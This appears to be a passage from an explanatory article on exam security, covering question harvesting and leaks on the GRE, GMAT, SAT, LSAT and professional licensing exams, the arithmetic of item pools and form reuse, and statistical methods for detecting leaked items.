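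The table shows the results for groups of different sizes, again with $m=0.5$:

| Harvesters | Even use: share of the pool and of a typical test | Uneven use: share of the pool | Uneven use: share of a typical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 12% |
| 5 | 23% | 20% | 44% |
| 10 | 40% | 32% | 64% |
| 20 | 64% | 45% | 79% |
| 40 | 87% | 62% | 87% |

Uneven item use does the most damage when there are few harvesters. By 40 harvesters, the customer gains as much from an evenly used pool as from an uneven one. With larger groups the uneven pool is slightly safer, because some of the rarely used items remain unknown, but by then the customer knows nearly nine questions in ten, so this is a poor defence.

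Test overlap gives the value of the first harvester directly. For two candidates picked at random, item $i$ appears in both tests with probability $r_i^2$. Adding these probabilities over the pool gives the expected number of shared items, and dividing by the test length $L$ gives the overlap:

$$\bar T=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i^2$$

Chen and colleagues rewrite this formula in terms of the mean and variance of the exposure rates. For the evenly used pool, the overlap is $400\times0.10^2/40$, or 10%. For the unevenly used pool, it is $(100\times0.30^2+300\times0.033^2)/40$, or 23%. A single harvester who remembers half of a test gives the customer half of the overlap, so the first row of the table shows 5% and 12%.

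These numbers make Cole's testimony about one or two good memorizers plausible. Two people with perfect memories would give a customer 40% of the test with the unevenly used pool and 19% with the evenly used one.

The same arithmetic may explain Kaplan's figures of about 200 questions and 70% to 80% coverage of a test. Eighteen harvesters who remember half of what they see would recover about 173 items from the unevenly used pool. Those items make up only 43% of the pool but 78% of a typical test. The 400-item pool is hypothetical, so the similarity is not evidence that the GRE pool was that size, but it does show that Kaplan's figures would also fit a pool well above 290 questions.

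The calculation assumes that harvesters see the same mix of items as everyone else. Kaplan's harvesters probably saw harder questions, because The Christian Science Monitor describes them as expert test-takers and an adaptive test gives strong candidates harder questions. Their tests would then have overlapped more with each other than with an average candidate's test, and their list would have been most useful to other strong candidates. On the other hand, Ferreira said he had just told people to remember what they could, and he thought it would have been more efficient to have each of them memorize ten questions.

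### Larger pools

ETS promised that each question would reach a smaller share of candidates. One way to do that is to enlarge the pool. The rule of thumb for adaptive tests is a pool 8 to 10 times the test length. Chen and colleagues derive similar numbers from the researcher Walter Way's recommendation that overlap in college admission tests should not exceed 15%. Meeting that limit requires a pool at least 6.7 times the test length, and a 10% limit requires one at least 10 times the test length.

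These are minimums for a pool in which the software uses every item equally often. The unevenly used pool in the example has 10 times as many items as the test and an overlap of 23%. Chen and colleagues calculate that at this pool size, the variance of the exposure rates must stay below 0.005 to keep the overlap under 15%. In the example it is about 0.013. Exposure caps can reduce the variance. In their simulation of a pool with 18 times as many items as the test, a cap of 0.20 combined with content-balancing rules reduced the overlap from about 30% to under 10%.

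But a limit on overlap mainly protects against one candidate telling another about the test. To keep 20 harvesters with $m=0.5$ from recovering more than 10% of the pool, an agency needs exposure rates of about 0.0105 or less, even if it uses all items equally often. For a 40-item test, that requires a pool of about 3,800 items, or 95 times the test length.

*Severity of Organized Item Theft in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Yi, Zhang and Chang, 2006) compared how three item-selection methods held up against organized theft and found that the damage could be very severe. The most vulnerable method was choosing the most informative item with Sympson-Hetter caps, the combination that the US military uses. It was probably more vulnerable because it still concentrates use on a limited group of items, as in the uneven example.

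The damage was especially severe when the thieves took the test early in a pool's life, presumably because more candidates could still use the stolen questions. Someone who stole questions from the first GRE pool in its first month would have had a useful list for ten more months.

### Rotation and rest periods

ETS began rotating its pools in January 1995 and sped up the development of new ones. Rotation makes a stolen list useless while the pool it came from is out of use. But each pool is smaller than ETS's whole stock of items, so ETS uses the items in the active pool more heavily.

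Suppose an agency has 1,600 items and gives 40-item tests with perfectly even use. It can put all the items in one pool, with an exposure rate of 0.025, or use four pools of 400 in turn, with a rate of 0.10 in whichever pool is live. Harvesters again remember half of what they see. A customer who learns everything they have collected will recognize these shares of the test:

| Situation | One pool of 1,600 | Four pools of 400, used in turn |
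|---|---|---|
| 20 harvesters, and the customer takes the test before the pool changes | 22% | 64% |
| 20 harvesters, and the customer takes the test after the change to a new pool | 22% | 0% |
| 80 harvesters, 20 for each of the four pools, and the pools return to use | 63% | 64% |

Rotation helps when a pool goes out of use before the stolen questions reach many customers. It hurts the agency when the questions spread within days and the pool stays in use for weeks. Once harvesters have worked through all four pools, reusing them gives almost no advantage over a single large pool. *The Effectiveness of Enhancing Test Security by Using Multiple Item Pools* (Zhang and Chang, 2005) examines this choice for tests that select items at random, and also finds that whether several pools protect a test better than one depends on the conditions.

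An agency can make old lists of stolen items harder to use by mixing items across pools before reusing them. Waugh and colleagues cite researchers who recommend giving items periodic "vacations" and shuffling pools unpredictably, so that a cheating candidate has to memorize many more questions. A customer who knows which of four unchanged pools is live needs to learn only the 257 or so items stolen from it, but after a reshuffle, any of about 1,030 stolen items could appear. Some customers will learn that many, but probably most won't.

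ETS later claimed to use enough pools to defeat a team of memorizers. FairTest objected that nobody outside the company had verified this.

### Live GRE questions on Asian websites

In August 2002 ETS announced that candidates had posted questions from the live computerized GRE on Chinese- and Korean-language websites. According to The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002), an unknown number of students in China, South Korea and Taiwan had sharply raised their verbal scores during the previous academic year by sharing questions.

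Carole Beere, who chaired the GRE's governing board, told CBS News that ETS had compared score changes in 40 countries and found a significant rise only in China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea. Government Technology reported that the sharp increase was limited to the verbal part. Candidates whose first language isn't English had the most to gain on that part, and a short vocabulary question is probably easier to remember than a mathematics problem.

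Some candidates disputed that cheating was common. One Tsinghua University graduate said in the South China Morning Post's *Students angry at US test changes* that most people studied on their own and that the percentage of cheats was "not especially big".

Websites like these don't need trained memorizers. The share of the pool that a group recovers depends almost entirely on $h$ multiplied by $m$, so a large group with poor memories can recover about as much as a small group with good ones. If 200 candidates each remember two of their 40 questions, they recover 63% of the evenly used 400-item pool, nearly as much as 20 harvesters who each remember 20. In the unevenly used pool, their list covers 78% of a typical test. ETS could identify and sue Kaplan, but it's much harder to stop hundreds of candidates who each post two questions.

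From October 2002, ETS suspended the computerized test in the affected places and returned to a paper test with no repeated questions. The more than 55,000 candidates a year there could now take the test on only two dates, one in November 2002 and one in March 2003, instead of almost any day.

ETS then tried to make a similar change worldwide. It planned to offer a new GRE on about 35 days a year instead of more than 250, with a completely new test each time. The new GRE would also have stopped selecting questions based on a candidate's answers, as described in The Polytechnic's *GRE exam changes cancelled by ETS* (2007). ETS cancelled the plan in 2007, after four years of work and $12 million. Its spokesman told The Harvard Crimson that there weren't enough seats and test centres for all candidates on so few days. ETS therefore kept testing continuously and reusing questions, the practice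 that had caused the problem.

### ScoreTop and the GMAT

The GMAT, the admission test for business schools, had the same weakness. For five years, the website ScoreTop sold "VIP access" to questions that were still in use for $30 a month. Candidates had apparently memorized the questions during the test. More than 6,000 people used the site to prepare, according to FairTest's *GMAT Cheating Scandal Illustrates Computerized Testing Vulnerability* (2008).

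FairTest writes that the GMAT's owner, the Graduate Management Admission Council, refreshed its pool periodically but reused the same questions for at least several weeks. The first GRE pool was used for much longer, eleven months, but a busy website can collect many questions in a few weeks. ScoreTop's 6,000 users average about 100 a month. If each of those 100 had posted two questions from a 40-item test, they would have recovered 39% of the evenly used 400-item pool in a month. In the unevenly used pool, their list would have covered 62% of a typical test. The real figures could be higher or lower, since some users may have posted nothing and others much more.

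In June 2008 the council announced that it had won a $2.35 million copyright judgment against ScoreTop. The court also allowed it to seize the site's records, including data that identified users. The council said it would first pursue the people who had posted live questions, and might also cancel the scores of others if compelling evidence showed they had knowingly broken its rules. As of July 2008, it was known to have cancelled only one score.

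## The SAT and LSAT: reusing whole test forms and deciding when to retire them

The adaptive GRE drew each test from a pool, so a list of stolen questions usually covered only part of the next candidate's test. A stolen paper SAT form could cover most of a later test, because the College Board, the US non-profit that owns the SAT, often reused questions and entire sections overseas from forms it had already given in the United States.

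Reuters investigated this practice in 2016. *Students who took SATs in Hong Kong had seen questions before*, Coconuts' reprint of the main Reuters article, describes Xingyuan Ding, who took the SAT in Hong Kong in December 2013. He had studied a booklet from a Shanghai preparation school that listed key words from the right answers on past SATs. Ding said he already knew the answers to about half of the critical reading section, and that he scored a perfect 800 on it.

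That section had 67 questions. A candidate who would normally get 70% right, but knows half the answers in advance, can expect to get 85% right, or about ten more questions. According to Reuters, one extra right answer adds 10 or 20 points, so the booklet could add 100 to 200 points to that candidate's score.

### Half the forms in stock had leaked

In June 2013, College Board officials reported in an internal presentation that nine of the 18 SAT forms they held worldwide had leaked in whole or in part, four of them through one Chinese website. The College Board had scheduled five of the nine for use outside the United States in the coming school year.

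Leaks were worse for the separate one-hour subject tests. Eight of the ten forms for the higher-level mathematics test had leaked, and so had ten of the 13 biology forms. Three of these leaked forms had never been used, so no limit on reuse could have protected them.

If half of an evenly used adaptive pool leaks, every customer recognizes about half of the test. When an agency uses fixed forms and half of them leak, a customer may recognize everything or nothing, depending on which form the agency picks, so knowing which form is coming next helps a great deal.

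The College Board responded by cutting test dates from six to four a year in South Korea, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, but not in China, its largest overseas market. It said it had no evidence that anyone had stolen test materials in China. Reuters calculated that fewer dates there would have cost the College Board $1.2 million to $1.5 million in revenue over the next fiscal year.

The College Board also kept using material from at least some of the nine leaked forms. Officials said they used it only in countries where they had not found the questions circulating. But candidates in Asia often travel abroad to take the SAT, and the presentation warned that South Koreans testing in Japan might see a form that had leaked in South Korea.

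Reuters later identified eight occasions since late 2013, beyond the incidents the College Board had announced, when test material circulated online before an overseas sitting. Education Week (2016) concluded that the breaches cast doubt on some of the scores Asian applicants had sent to US colleges.

### How preparation companies collected the questions

Some companies had people take the exam and memorize it. Peng Wu, a manager at Sanli, the company that produced Ding's booklet, said some preparation centres had "friends" in the United States who secretly photographed the forms. The companies also read what American teenagers wrote online. After the US sitting in December 2015, someone posted a link on Reddit to a 21-page file of remembered questions. According to people in the preparation industry, the College Board reused parts of that test in East Asia a month later.

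In March 2016 the College Board introduced a redesigned SAT, which made the old booklets obsolete. It barred tutors and other non-applicants from the first sitting and moved suspicious registrants to the May exam. It planned to publish the May form afterwards, so anything they memorized would soon be public anyway.

NDTV, which carried a second Reuters article, reports that one company, Sanli, instead sent 11 teachers to the United States to question 40 of its own students as they left the test centres. If all 40 students had the same form and each remembered a random tenth of it, together they would recover 98.5% of it ($1-0.9^{40}$). If they were split evenly between two forms, they would recover 88% of each. Later that month, Reuters saw two documents containing entire sections of that day's exams.

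The College Board sent websites 18 take-down notices in the year before the Reuters investigation. The notices were harder to enforce in China, where vendors advertised copies of past SATs on the shopping site Taobao. *Chinese co helps students game SAT*, another Reuters article, published by Prothom Alo, reports that New Oriental, China's largest private education company, posted a reading passage in December 2016, three days after it had appeared on a US exam. New Oriental was also a business partner of ETS, which the College Board paid to protect the SAT.

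### Why the College Board went ahead despite warnings

The College Board received specific warnings before several sittings:

| Sitting | Warning | What the College Board did |
|---|---|---|
| May 2013, South Korea | Police reported that preparation schools had obtained the exam | Cancelled it nationwide |
| October 2014, East Asia | A tutor sent what he believed was a full copy, days before | Gave the exam, then withheld all scores from China and South Korea |
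| January 2015, Asia | The same tutor sent what he believed was the next exam | Gave the exam and delayed scores |
| October 2015, China and elsewhere | A source in China sent images from the US form of March 2015 | Gave the exam |
| January 2016, Asia | The College Board confirmed that a form was for sale | Cancelled in mainland China and Macau, gave the exam elsewhere and delayed some scores |

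In a letter to Reuters, College Board (2016) described how it made these decisions. If it learned of a leak early enough, it replaced the form in the affected areas. If test day was close and only a few people seemed to have the material, it might give the exam anyway and check the results for cheating. If many people had the material, it canceled the exam. In May 2013 and January 2016, it had no time to deliver a different form.

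The letter says that the source's information about October 2015 lacked specific facts. ETS also distrusted him because he had previously stolen test material, and thought he was trying to get information from them. The letter adds that ETS had shipped the tests in lock boxes and that there was no evidence anyone had the form.

This form had already been used in the United States six months earlier, so nobody needed to open the lock box protecting the new booklets to get it. On 18 September, two weeks before the exam, a Chinese website posted several of the reading passages. The College Board could have compared its planned form with what was already online, whether or not it trusted the source.

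The College Board's distrust of anonymous tips was reasonable in general. It may receive them before any sitting, and if it cancelled after each one, a hoaxer could stop an exam with an e-mail. But it had other ways to check. In January 2014 it had reused reading sections from a December 2012 US exam that a Shanghai preparation school had given its students for practice. The principal of one international school questioned his students afterwards, and nine admitted that they had studied at the preparation school and seen the entire test in advance.

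A shortage of forms probably also made it harder to replace leaked ones. According to the letter, the College Board checked in December 2013 whether it had enough forms to last until the old SAT ended in January 2016. It included some forms set aside as backups for another exam and built one more from secure questions. Its team considered the risk of several breaches before the same sitting, but noted that this had never happened in the organization's history.

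A new form can take up to 30 months to develop, according to Coconuts. If the College Board had begun replacing the nine leaked forms in June 2013, the slowest replacement would have been ready by December 2015, a month before the last sitting of the old SAT.

### Reuse after 2016

The Fiscal Times reports that the College Board's president promised to cut back on reuse. But in January 2017 an exam in Asia again contained parts of a US form, this time from June 2016. THE Journal's *College Board Tightens SAT Security But Continues Using Old U.S. Tests Overseas* (2017) reports that the June form was already widely available in China. The College Board cancelled the scores of an undisclosed number of overseas candidates.

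The reverse seems to have happened in August 2018, when American students said that their 25 August exam was the form used overseas in October 2017. *Taking the SAT is hard enough* (Los Angeles Times, 2018) quotes a 16-year-old who said he had found "the exact same questions" online afterwards, with an answer key. *Was the SAT Leaked?* (Gewertz, 2018) reports that a Florida father sued the College Board and ETS, arguing that reuse had put his daughter at a disadvantage. Over 2,100 people signed a petition to invalidate all US scores from August.

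The College Board didn't confirm that it had reused the form. It told Deseret News (*Social media says the SATs leaked*) that it analyses certain scores after every exam and cancels them if students have gained an unfair advantage. The analysis can catch a candidate with a suspicious result, but it doesn't help someone who narrowly lost a university place to a cheat it missed.

The College Board confirmed to Reuters that it reused test material and said it would continue to do so with the redesigned SAT. Two years later, however, Gewertz wrote that it had not acknowledged reusing any tests or questions.

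### What the digital SAT changed

The College Board replaced the paper SAT with an adaptive digital test, abroad in March 2023 and in the United States in 2024. Priscilla Rodriguez, who leads the SAT program, said in *The New Digital SAT* (Najarro, 2024) that the new test was more secure against cheating. There are no booklets to steal from a shipment, and the questions vary from one student to the next.

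In January 2026, The New York Times' *Students Are Finding New Ways to Cheat on the SAT* reported that apparent copies of recent digital questions were circulating on social media and on websites, mainly in China. According to Cho's Korean summary of the report, *디지털로 바뀐 美수능 SAT 문제 유출 의혹…中사이트서 거래 정황*, a tutor in Europe told the College Board in November 2025 that several years' worth of live questions had leaked. The tutor said at least some of the questions on one paid site, bluebook.plus, had appeared in recent exams. The site had about 875,000 visits that month.

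The College Board replied that cheating was very rare and that scores had remained stable. It acknowledged that it knew of screenshots apparently taken during tests. It also said it draws questions from a bank of hundreds of thousands.

If all 200,000 of those questions were used equally often, a complete copy of one candidate's test would hardly help another. A digital SAT has 98 questions, so two candidates would share an average of $98^2/200{,}000$, or about 0.05 questions.

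Yet later in 2026, people complained that copies were circulating only hours before the exam. According to UDN's *499美元AI作弊軟體入侵SAT 美國急補漏洞*, tutors and candidates in Uzbekistan reported that questions had appeared on Telegram five hours before the March exam started there. A tutor in Europe made a similar complaint in October. The thieves exploit time zones by copying questions in places such as New Zealand and selling them in countries that test later.

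The College Board had not confirmed that these questions were genuine. If they were, and if they helped buyers, the College Board must draw the tests for a given date from a much smaller pool than its whole bank. It also plans to narrow the gap between starting times worldwide in 2027, which would make little sense if candidates in different time zones shared almost no questions.

The digital format also lets software copy questions during the test. A program called Auto SAT, which went on sale in March 2026 for $499, sent the questions on a candidate's screen to a chatbot and displayed the answers. Such software could presumably also save every question exactly, which no memorizer can do. Tatler (2026), a student newspaper, reports that the College Board changed its testing software to block the program and sued the alleged makers on 30 April in a federal court in Pennsylvania. UDN writes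 that the lawsuit ended, partly because the College Board could not deliver the court papers to the defendants.

A digital bank is also exposed to hacking. In November 2026 the College Board disclosed that hackers had accessed some student accounts. WFTV's *Nonprofit that runs the SAT* reports that the hackers did not appear to have reached test scores or other content.

### The LSAT leaves China and returns to test centres

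The LSAT, the US law school admission test, went online during the pandemic, and many candidates took it at home. In August 2025 its owner, the Law School Admission Council (LSAC), said it would suspend online testing in mainland China after the October exam. *Online LSAT Testing To Shut Down in China Over Cheating Concerns* (Yona, 2025) dates the announcement to 18 August. LSAC offered no in-person testing there, so the suspension stopped all LSAT testing in mainland China. According to the ABA Journal, about 500 people took the test there in the 2024–25 cycle.

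Krinsky (2025), in *Temporarily Suspending Online LSAT Testing in Mainland China*, explained that LSAC was acting because individuals and companies there were organizing cheating and becoming "increasingly aggressive". They claimed to offer cheating services for virtually every standardized test. Her notice doesn't describe their methods or mention leaked questions. JD Journal's *Law Schools on Alert* (2025) describes cheating rings that charged up to $8,000 and used hidden cameras, remote access to candidates' computers and previously harvested questions.

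On 11 February 2026, LSAC announced that almost all candidates worldwide would have to take the LSAT at a test centre from August 2026, and it confirmed the rule when it opened registration on 19 May (TaxProf Blog, 2026). People can still apply to test remotely if they need medical accommodations that a test centre can't provide, or if they live more than 180 miles or three hours from one (Krinsky, 2026, *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle*). That summer, LSAC's *LSAT Delivery Changes Coming Soon* (2026) repeated that the test's format and content would stay the same.

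The stated reason was the long-term security and integrity of the test. Krinsky's February notice, *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security*, also reported that remote candidates made up about 40% of the total but accounted for most score holds, which delay a result while LSAC reviews it. If their share of the holds was just over half, a remote candidate was about one and a half times as likely to have a score held as someone in a test centre. A hold doesn't prove cheating, so this is only indirect evidence that remote testing was less secure.

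Test centres also make it harder to record the questions. The 20 harvesters who recovered 64% of the evenly used GRE-style pool from memory would recover 88% with cameras that capture everything. Requiring candidates to test in a centre also stops someone else from taking over their computer at home, which may have been the more urgent problem. Krinsky wrote that in-centre testing "is not a panacea", and candidates can still remember questions.

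The change required many more test-centre seats. In August 2025, 26,559 people took the LSAT, 39% of them remotely. LSAC aimed to have more than 32,000 seats for August 2026, according to the ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal* (2026).

### What it costs to replace a form

People familiar with the process told Reuters that one version of the SAT cost about $1 million to develop. The old SAT had 170 questions and an essay, and the redesigned one had 154 questions and an optional essay. Dividing the full cost, including the essay and form assembly, by the number of questions gives about $5,900 to $6,500 per question. At that rate, a 150-question form would cost between $880,000 and $970,000.

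Part of that money goes to questions that never appear on a scored test. In the US military's tryout, 47% to 67% of questions passed. At those rates, an agency has to write about 225 to 320 questions to get 150 usable ones.

The College Board said that using each form only once might more than double the fee. That is more plausible if only candidates in East Asia pay for the new forms used there than if all candidates do. Six new forms a year for East Asia would cost about $6 million. That is about $94 for each of the 64,000 people who took the SAT there in 2013–14, nearly as much as the 2016 fee of $107.50, but it would be only $6 each if spread across a million candidates worldwide. The College Board's estimate presumably included new forms for US dates and backups. Even so, if a million people paid twice the basic fee of $54.50, the extra money would buy about 54 new forms a year, three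 times the entire stock of 2013.

At $5,900 each, a bank of 200,000 questions for the digital SAT would have cost nearly $1.2 billion, more than the College Board's revenue of $841 million in the year to June 2014. The College Board must have found a much cheaper way to produce questions, or it counts many close variants of the same question separately.

### When to retire a form

The simplest rule is to retire a form after a fixed number of uses. An agency can plan for this, and each additional use spreads the cost of development further. But each use is also another chance for the form to leak. Suppose a form costs $1 million, is secure before its first use, and leaks with the same probability every time the agency uses it:

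| Number of uses | Average cost per use | Chance it leaked before the last use, at 5% per use | At 20% per use | At 50% per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | $500,000 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | $333,000 | 10% | 36% | 75% |
| 5 | $200,000 | 19% | 59% | 94% |

A limit of three uses looks fairly safe if the probability is 5% and very risky if it is 50%. Most of the savings come from the second use, which halves the cost per use, while a fifth use saves only $50,000 more than stopping at four. For the SAT after 2013, the probability was probably toward the high end of the table, because preparation companies were collecting every US exam.

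An agency can also retire a form when someone finds a leaked copy. This rule responds to actual theft, but the agency has to find the copy, confirm that it's genuine and still have time to send out a replacement. Forms whose leaked copies are best hidden are likely to stay in use the longest. The rule also depends on what counts as a leak. The College Board considered a form compromised if any part had leaked, but it continued to use portions of such forms.

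A third reason to retire a question is statistical drift, in which the question starts to look easier than it did before. Zara treated this as one sign of compromise. But the agency can only detect drift after reusing the question, so a leak may already have helped some test takers. Drift can also have causes other than leaks, such as better teaching.

Whatever the trigger, the agency should replace a form when the expected damage from using it again exceeds the cost of a replacement. If the form has leaked with probability $p$ and using a leaked form does damage worth $H$, the expected damage is $pH$. With $p$ at one half, as in the stock of 2013, and a replacement at $1 million, the agency should replace the form once $H$ exceeds $2 million, or about $190 for each of the roughly 10,700 candidates at one East Asian sitting. Many candidates spent thousands of dollars on preparation courses,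 so $190 seems a low price for a valid result.

However, colleges and honest candidates bear more of that damage than the agency does. Colleges admit the wrong applicants, and honest candidates lose places or wait for delayed scores. The College Board paid for its new forms, so it had a financial reason to reuse old ones for longer than colleges and honest candidates would have wanted. Neal Kingston, a security specialist who had worked at ETS, told Reuters that using each form once was best for validity, but that the College Board needed to balance security against cost.

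### Did the Navy's reused questions become easier?

The US Navy reuses questions in the exams that help decide who advances to enlisted ranks E-4 to E-7. *Navy Promotion Testing Research* (Kubisiak, Kaplan and Zorzie, 2020) analysed the Navy's exam records to see how questions performed after repeated use. The study compared each question's difficulty from one use to the next, along with its correlation with the total score, which shows how well the question separates strong from weak candidates. It grouped the results by the number of exam rounds between uses, and separated questions first used before 2015 from newer ones. It also looked at sailors who took an exam more than once.

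Significantly more questions became easier than became harder. Among sailors who did better on one kind of question than the other, significantly more did better on repeated questions than on new ones. One would expect both results if some sailors remembered questions or passed them on, but better training could also make old questions easier.

The effect of waiting longer is less clear. The report's summary calls the share of questions that became easier "relatively stable" across different gaps, but also says that it fell as the gap grew, so any decline was probably modest. The share that became harder rose with longer gaps, possibly because equipment and procedures had changed since the Navy first used the questions. Leaving a question unused for a long time can therefore make it worse even if nobody has leaked it.

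Kubisiak and colleagues found no clear evidence to support specific changes, such as a longer gap between uses. They recommended that agencies set a limit on how often they use a question and keep checking how it performs.

They also cite many studies of repeat testing, including on medical and licensing exams, that found no strong sign of harm from reuse. In one, when candidates retaking a credentialing exam saw a question they had previously got wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 68% of the time. Seeing a question once without learning the answer apparently helped them little.

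The Asian preparation companies supplied those answers, which probably explains much of the difference between these results and the SAT's, so a reuse limit that works for a medical exam can't simply be copied to the SAT. A Navy question that shows no change after several uses may still be good, and retiring it would waste the money spent writing it. But the December 2015 SAT form was unsafe to reuse after a single sitting.

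## Licensing exams: detecting harvested questions and candidates who had them

A rule for retiring leaked questions works only if the agency can tell which ones have leaked. If nobody sends in a copy, the agency has to look for signs of leaks in candidates' answers or obtain what the harvesters collected. US licensing and certification boards have tried both. They have also tried to identify the candidates who used the leaked questions, which is riskier because a mistake can end an honest person's career.

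### The physical therapy exam

Physical therapists must pass the National Physical Therapy Examination to work in the United States. The Federation of State Boards of Physical Therapy, which owns the exam, offered it continuously until 2011, much as ETS did with the computerized GRE.

In July 2010 the Federation stopped registering graduates of physical therapy schools in Egypt, India, Pakistan and the Philippines. In its notice, which an immigration-law website reprinted as *Physical therapists from several counties to be barred*, the Federation blamed "pervasive, ongoing security breaches" by significant numbers of these graduates. They would have to wait for a separate exam, the NPTE-YRLY. Judging by its name, this exam was probably to be held once a year, which would have made remembered questions much less useful.

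The Federation said that graduates and several preparation companies that catered to them had shared recalled questions in a "systematic and methodical" way. According to *PT exam leak leads to blacklisting of RP*, on the website of the Philippine labour organization NTUC Phl, the Federation based this on forensic analysis of exam results and on legal actions in several countries. The most important of these was a raid on the St. Louis Review Center in Manila.

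Rey Matias, who chaired the Philippine board for the profession, told GMA News that the cause was recalled questions and not a leak. Recall doesn't require anyone inside the Federation to betray it, so the distinction affects who is to blame, but the next candidate can use a remembered question as easily as a stolen one.

The suspension also applied to graduates who had never seen a recalled question. The Federation lifted it after about three months but classified graduates from the four countries as "restricted groups", according to NTUC Phl's *US lifts test ban on Pinoy physical therapy graduates* (2010). These graduates then had to take a separate version of the exam, the NPTE-i.

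Three graduates of Philippine programs challenged this rule in Georgia. On 9 February 2011 a state judge barred the Georgia licensing board and the Federation from enforcing it there. The judge found that the Georgia board had skipped the formal steps for making a rule and had exceeded its legal authority. The judge didn't rule on the graduates' claims that the rule violated their constitutional rights to due process and equal protection.

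The Federation then put all physical therapist candidates under the same restriction. It ended continuous testing for them on 30 June 2011 and offered three dates for the rest of that year: 7 September, 20 October and 5 December. Physical therapist assistants, who take a separate version, could still test continuously at that point.

When everyone takes the exam on the same day, a candidate who remembers questions can't help anyone until the next date. Between the 2011 dates, the Federation had about six weeks to find out which questions had leaked and build a form without them. It said fixed dates would let it ensure that no form contained previously compromised items, but it could exclude only the items it knew had been compromised. Sharing continued, and in 2015 the Federation penalized more than 250 candidates who had allegedly accessed or shared exam content on social media.

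### What fixed dates cost candidates

Fixed dates seem bound to make new graduates wait longer for a licence. The Federation's research chief and chief executive, Mueller and Newman, in *Does Fixed-Date Testing Disadvantage NPTE Candidates?*, report the opposite for first attempts:

| Physical therapist candidates | 2008–2010, continuous testing | 2023–2025, fixed dates |
|---|---|---|
| Average days from graduation to first attempt | 66 | 47 |
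| Average days to second attempt | 143 | 173 |
| Share who first tested before graduating | 5.5% | 33.2% |
| First-time pass rate | 87.1% | 85.1% |

Much of the shorter wait probably comes from the Federation making it easier for students to take the exam before they graduate, which it could have done under continuous testing too. Candidates who fail do wait longer, though the average wait falls to 141 days if those who skipped a test date are left out. Mueller and Newman link the lower pass rate to the pandemic, after which pass rates on many other professional exams fell similarly.

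The Federation now tests on two days each quarter. It also uses retired forms in the practice exam it sells, so they still have some value.

The US medical licensing exam is also moving to fewer, designated test dates, starting in 2028. In July 2026 its sponsors defended the decision, citing technological and security problems that face all high-stakes tests. The sponsors gave medical schools 18 months' notice, according to the Alliance for Academic Internal Medicine's *USMLE Issues Letter to Address Transition to Designated Test Dates* (2026).

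### Doctors who shared recalled questions

On 7 December 2009, US marshals with a court order seized materials from the home of Rajender Arora, who ran a New Jersey review course for doctors. Lawyers and security staff from the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which certifies specialists in that field, accompanied them. ABIM announced in January 2010 that it was suing Arora and his company for copyright infringement and theft of trade secrets.

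Arora encouraged doctors to write down the questions after their exam and send them to him. Jones (2010), in *Doctors Caught Cheating on ABIM Certification Exam*, quotes a source who described "reams of emails" in which doctors told him what they were doing.

On 9 June 2010 ABIM sanctioned 139 doctors for soliciting or sharing questions (ABIM, 2010). It also sued five whom it counted among the worst offenders. The lawsuits included a claim for breach of contract (American Medical News, 2010). ABIM suspended certifications for up to five years, barred for at least a year doctors who hadn't yet passed, and removed hundreds of questions from its pool, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Internal Medicine Board Cites 144 Physicians for Cheating on Exam*.

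Radiology had a similar problem without a company at the centre of it. In January 2012 CNN reported that residents (doctors in specialist training) routinely memorized questions from their certification exam and wrote them down for the next group in lists they called "recalls". According to Diagnostic Imaging's *CNN investigation targets radiology board exam cheating*, CNN obtained at least 15 years' worth of recalls, with answers, from a residents' website and a shared military server.

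The American Board of Radiology took half of each year's questions from earlier exams, according to Health Imaging's *ABR cracks down on exam recalls*, so a resident with a complete set of recalls could have seen up to half of the exam beforehand. Some training programs encouraged residents to use recalls. Radiologists disagreed about whether this was cheating. AuntMinnie's *Controversy erupts over CNN article on board 'recalls'* (2012) reports that some regarded it as part of how residents learn.

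The board's director said the practice had been going on for a long time but couldn't say when it began. The board had sent training programs a stricter security policy in April 2011, nine months before the report, and planned to introduce in 2013 a new exam based on clinical cases.

### Spotting a leaked question in the answers

When a question leaks, some candidates who would have got it wrong start to get it right. Suppose 100 candidates answer an item, and the agency expects 50 right answers given their abilities, but 65 are right. If the item is secure, that count has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100\times0.5\times0.5}=5$, so the result is three standard deviations too high:

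$$z=\frac{65-50}{5}=3$$

A $z$ of 3 or more, which looks like strong evidence against a single item, occurs by chance about once in 740 tries. An agency that monitors 4,000 secure items can therefore expect about five false alarms per check, and about 280 over a year of weekly checks with 100 fresh answers per item each time.

A leak that reaches few candidates is also hard to see. Suppose a share $\pi$ of candidates know the item and always get it right, while everyone else has a 50% chance. After $n$ answers, there are on average $n\pi/2$ extra right answers. Dividing by the standard deviation, $\sqrt{n}/2$, gives an expected $z$ of $\pi\sqrt{n}$, which reaches 3 after $9/\pi^2$ answers:

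| Share of candidates who know the item | Answers needed | Candidates who benefit by then | Sessions needed at an exposure rate of 0.20 | Sessions needed at an exposure rate of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100 | 30 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 900 | 90 | 4,500 | 18,000 |
| 5% | 3,600 | 180 | 18,000 | 72,000 |

Exposure control therefore makes leaks slower to detect. With a lower exposure rate, fewer candidates per session benefit from a leaked item, but the agency also collects evidence about it more slowly. In this example, the same number of candidates benefit before the alarm at both exposure rates.

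Veerkamp and Glas (2000), in *Detection of Known Items in Adaptive Testing*, proposed borrowing a tool from factory quality control. The agency re-estimates an item's statistics from new answers and adds up small signs of change in a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. If $z_t$ measures how much easier the item looks than it should in batch $t$, a standard CUSUM is

$$C_t=\max(0,\;C_{t-1}+z_t-k)$$

The allowance $k$ stops small random deviations from piling up, and the agency investigates the item when $C_t$ passes a limit. Here is an invented example with $k=0.5$ and a limit of 5:

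| Batch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_t$ | 0.3 | −0.6 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| $C_t$ | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 5.1 |

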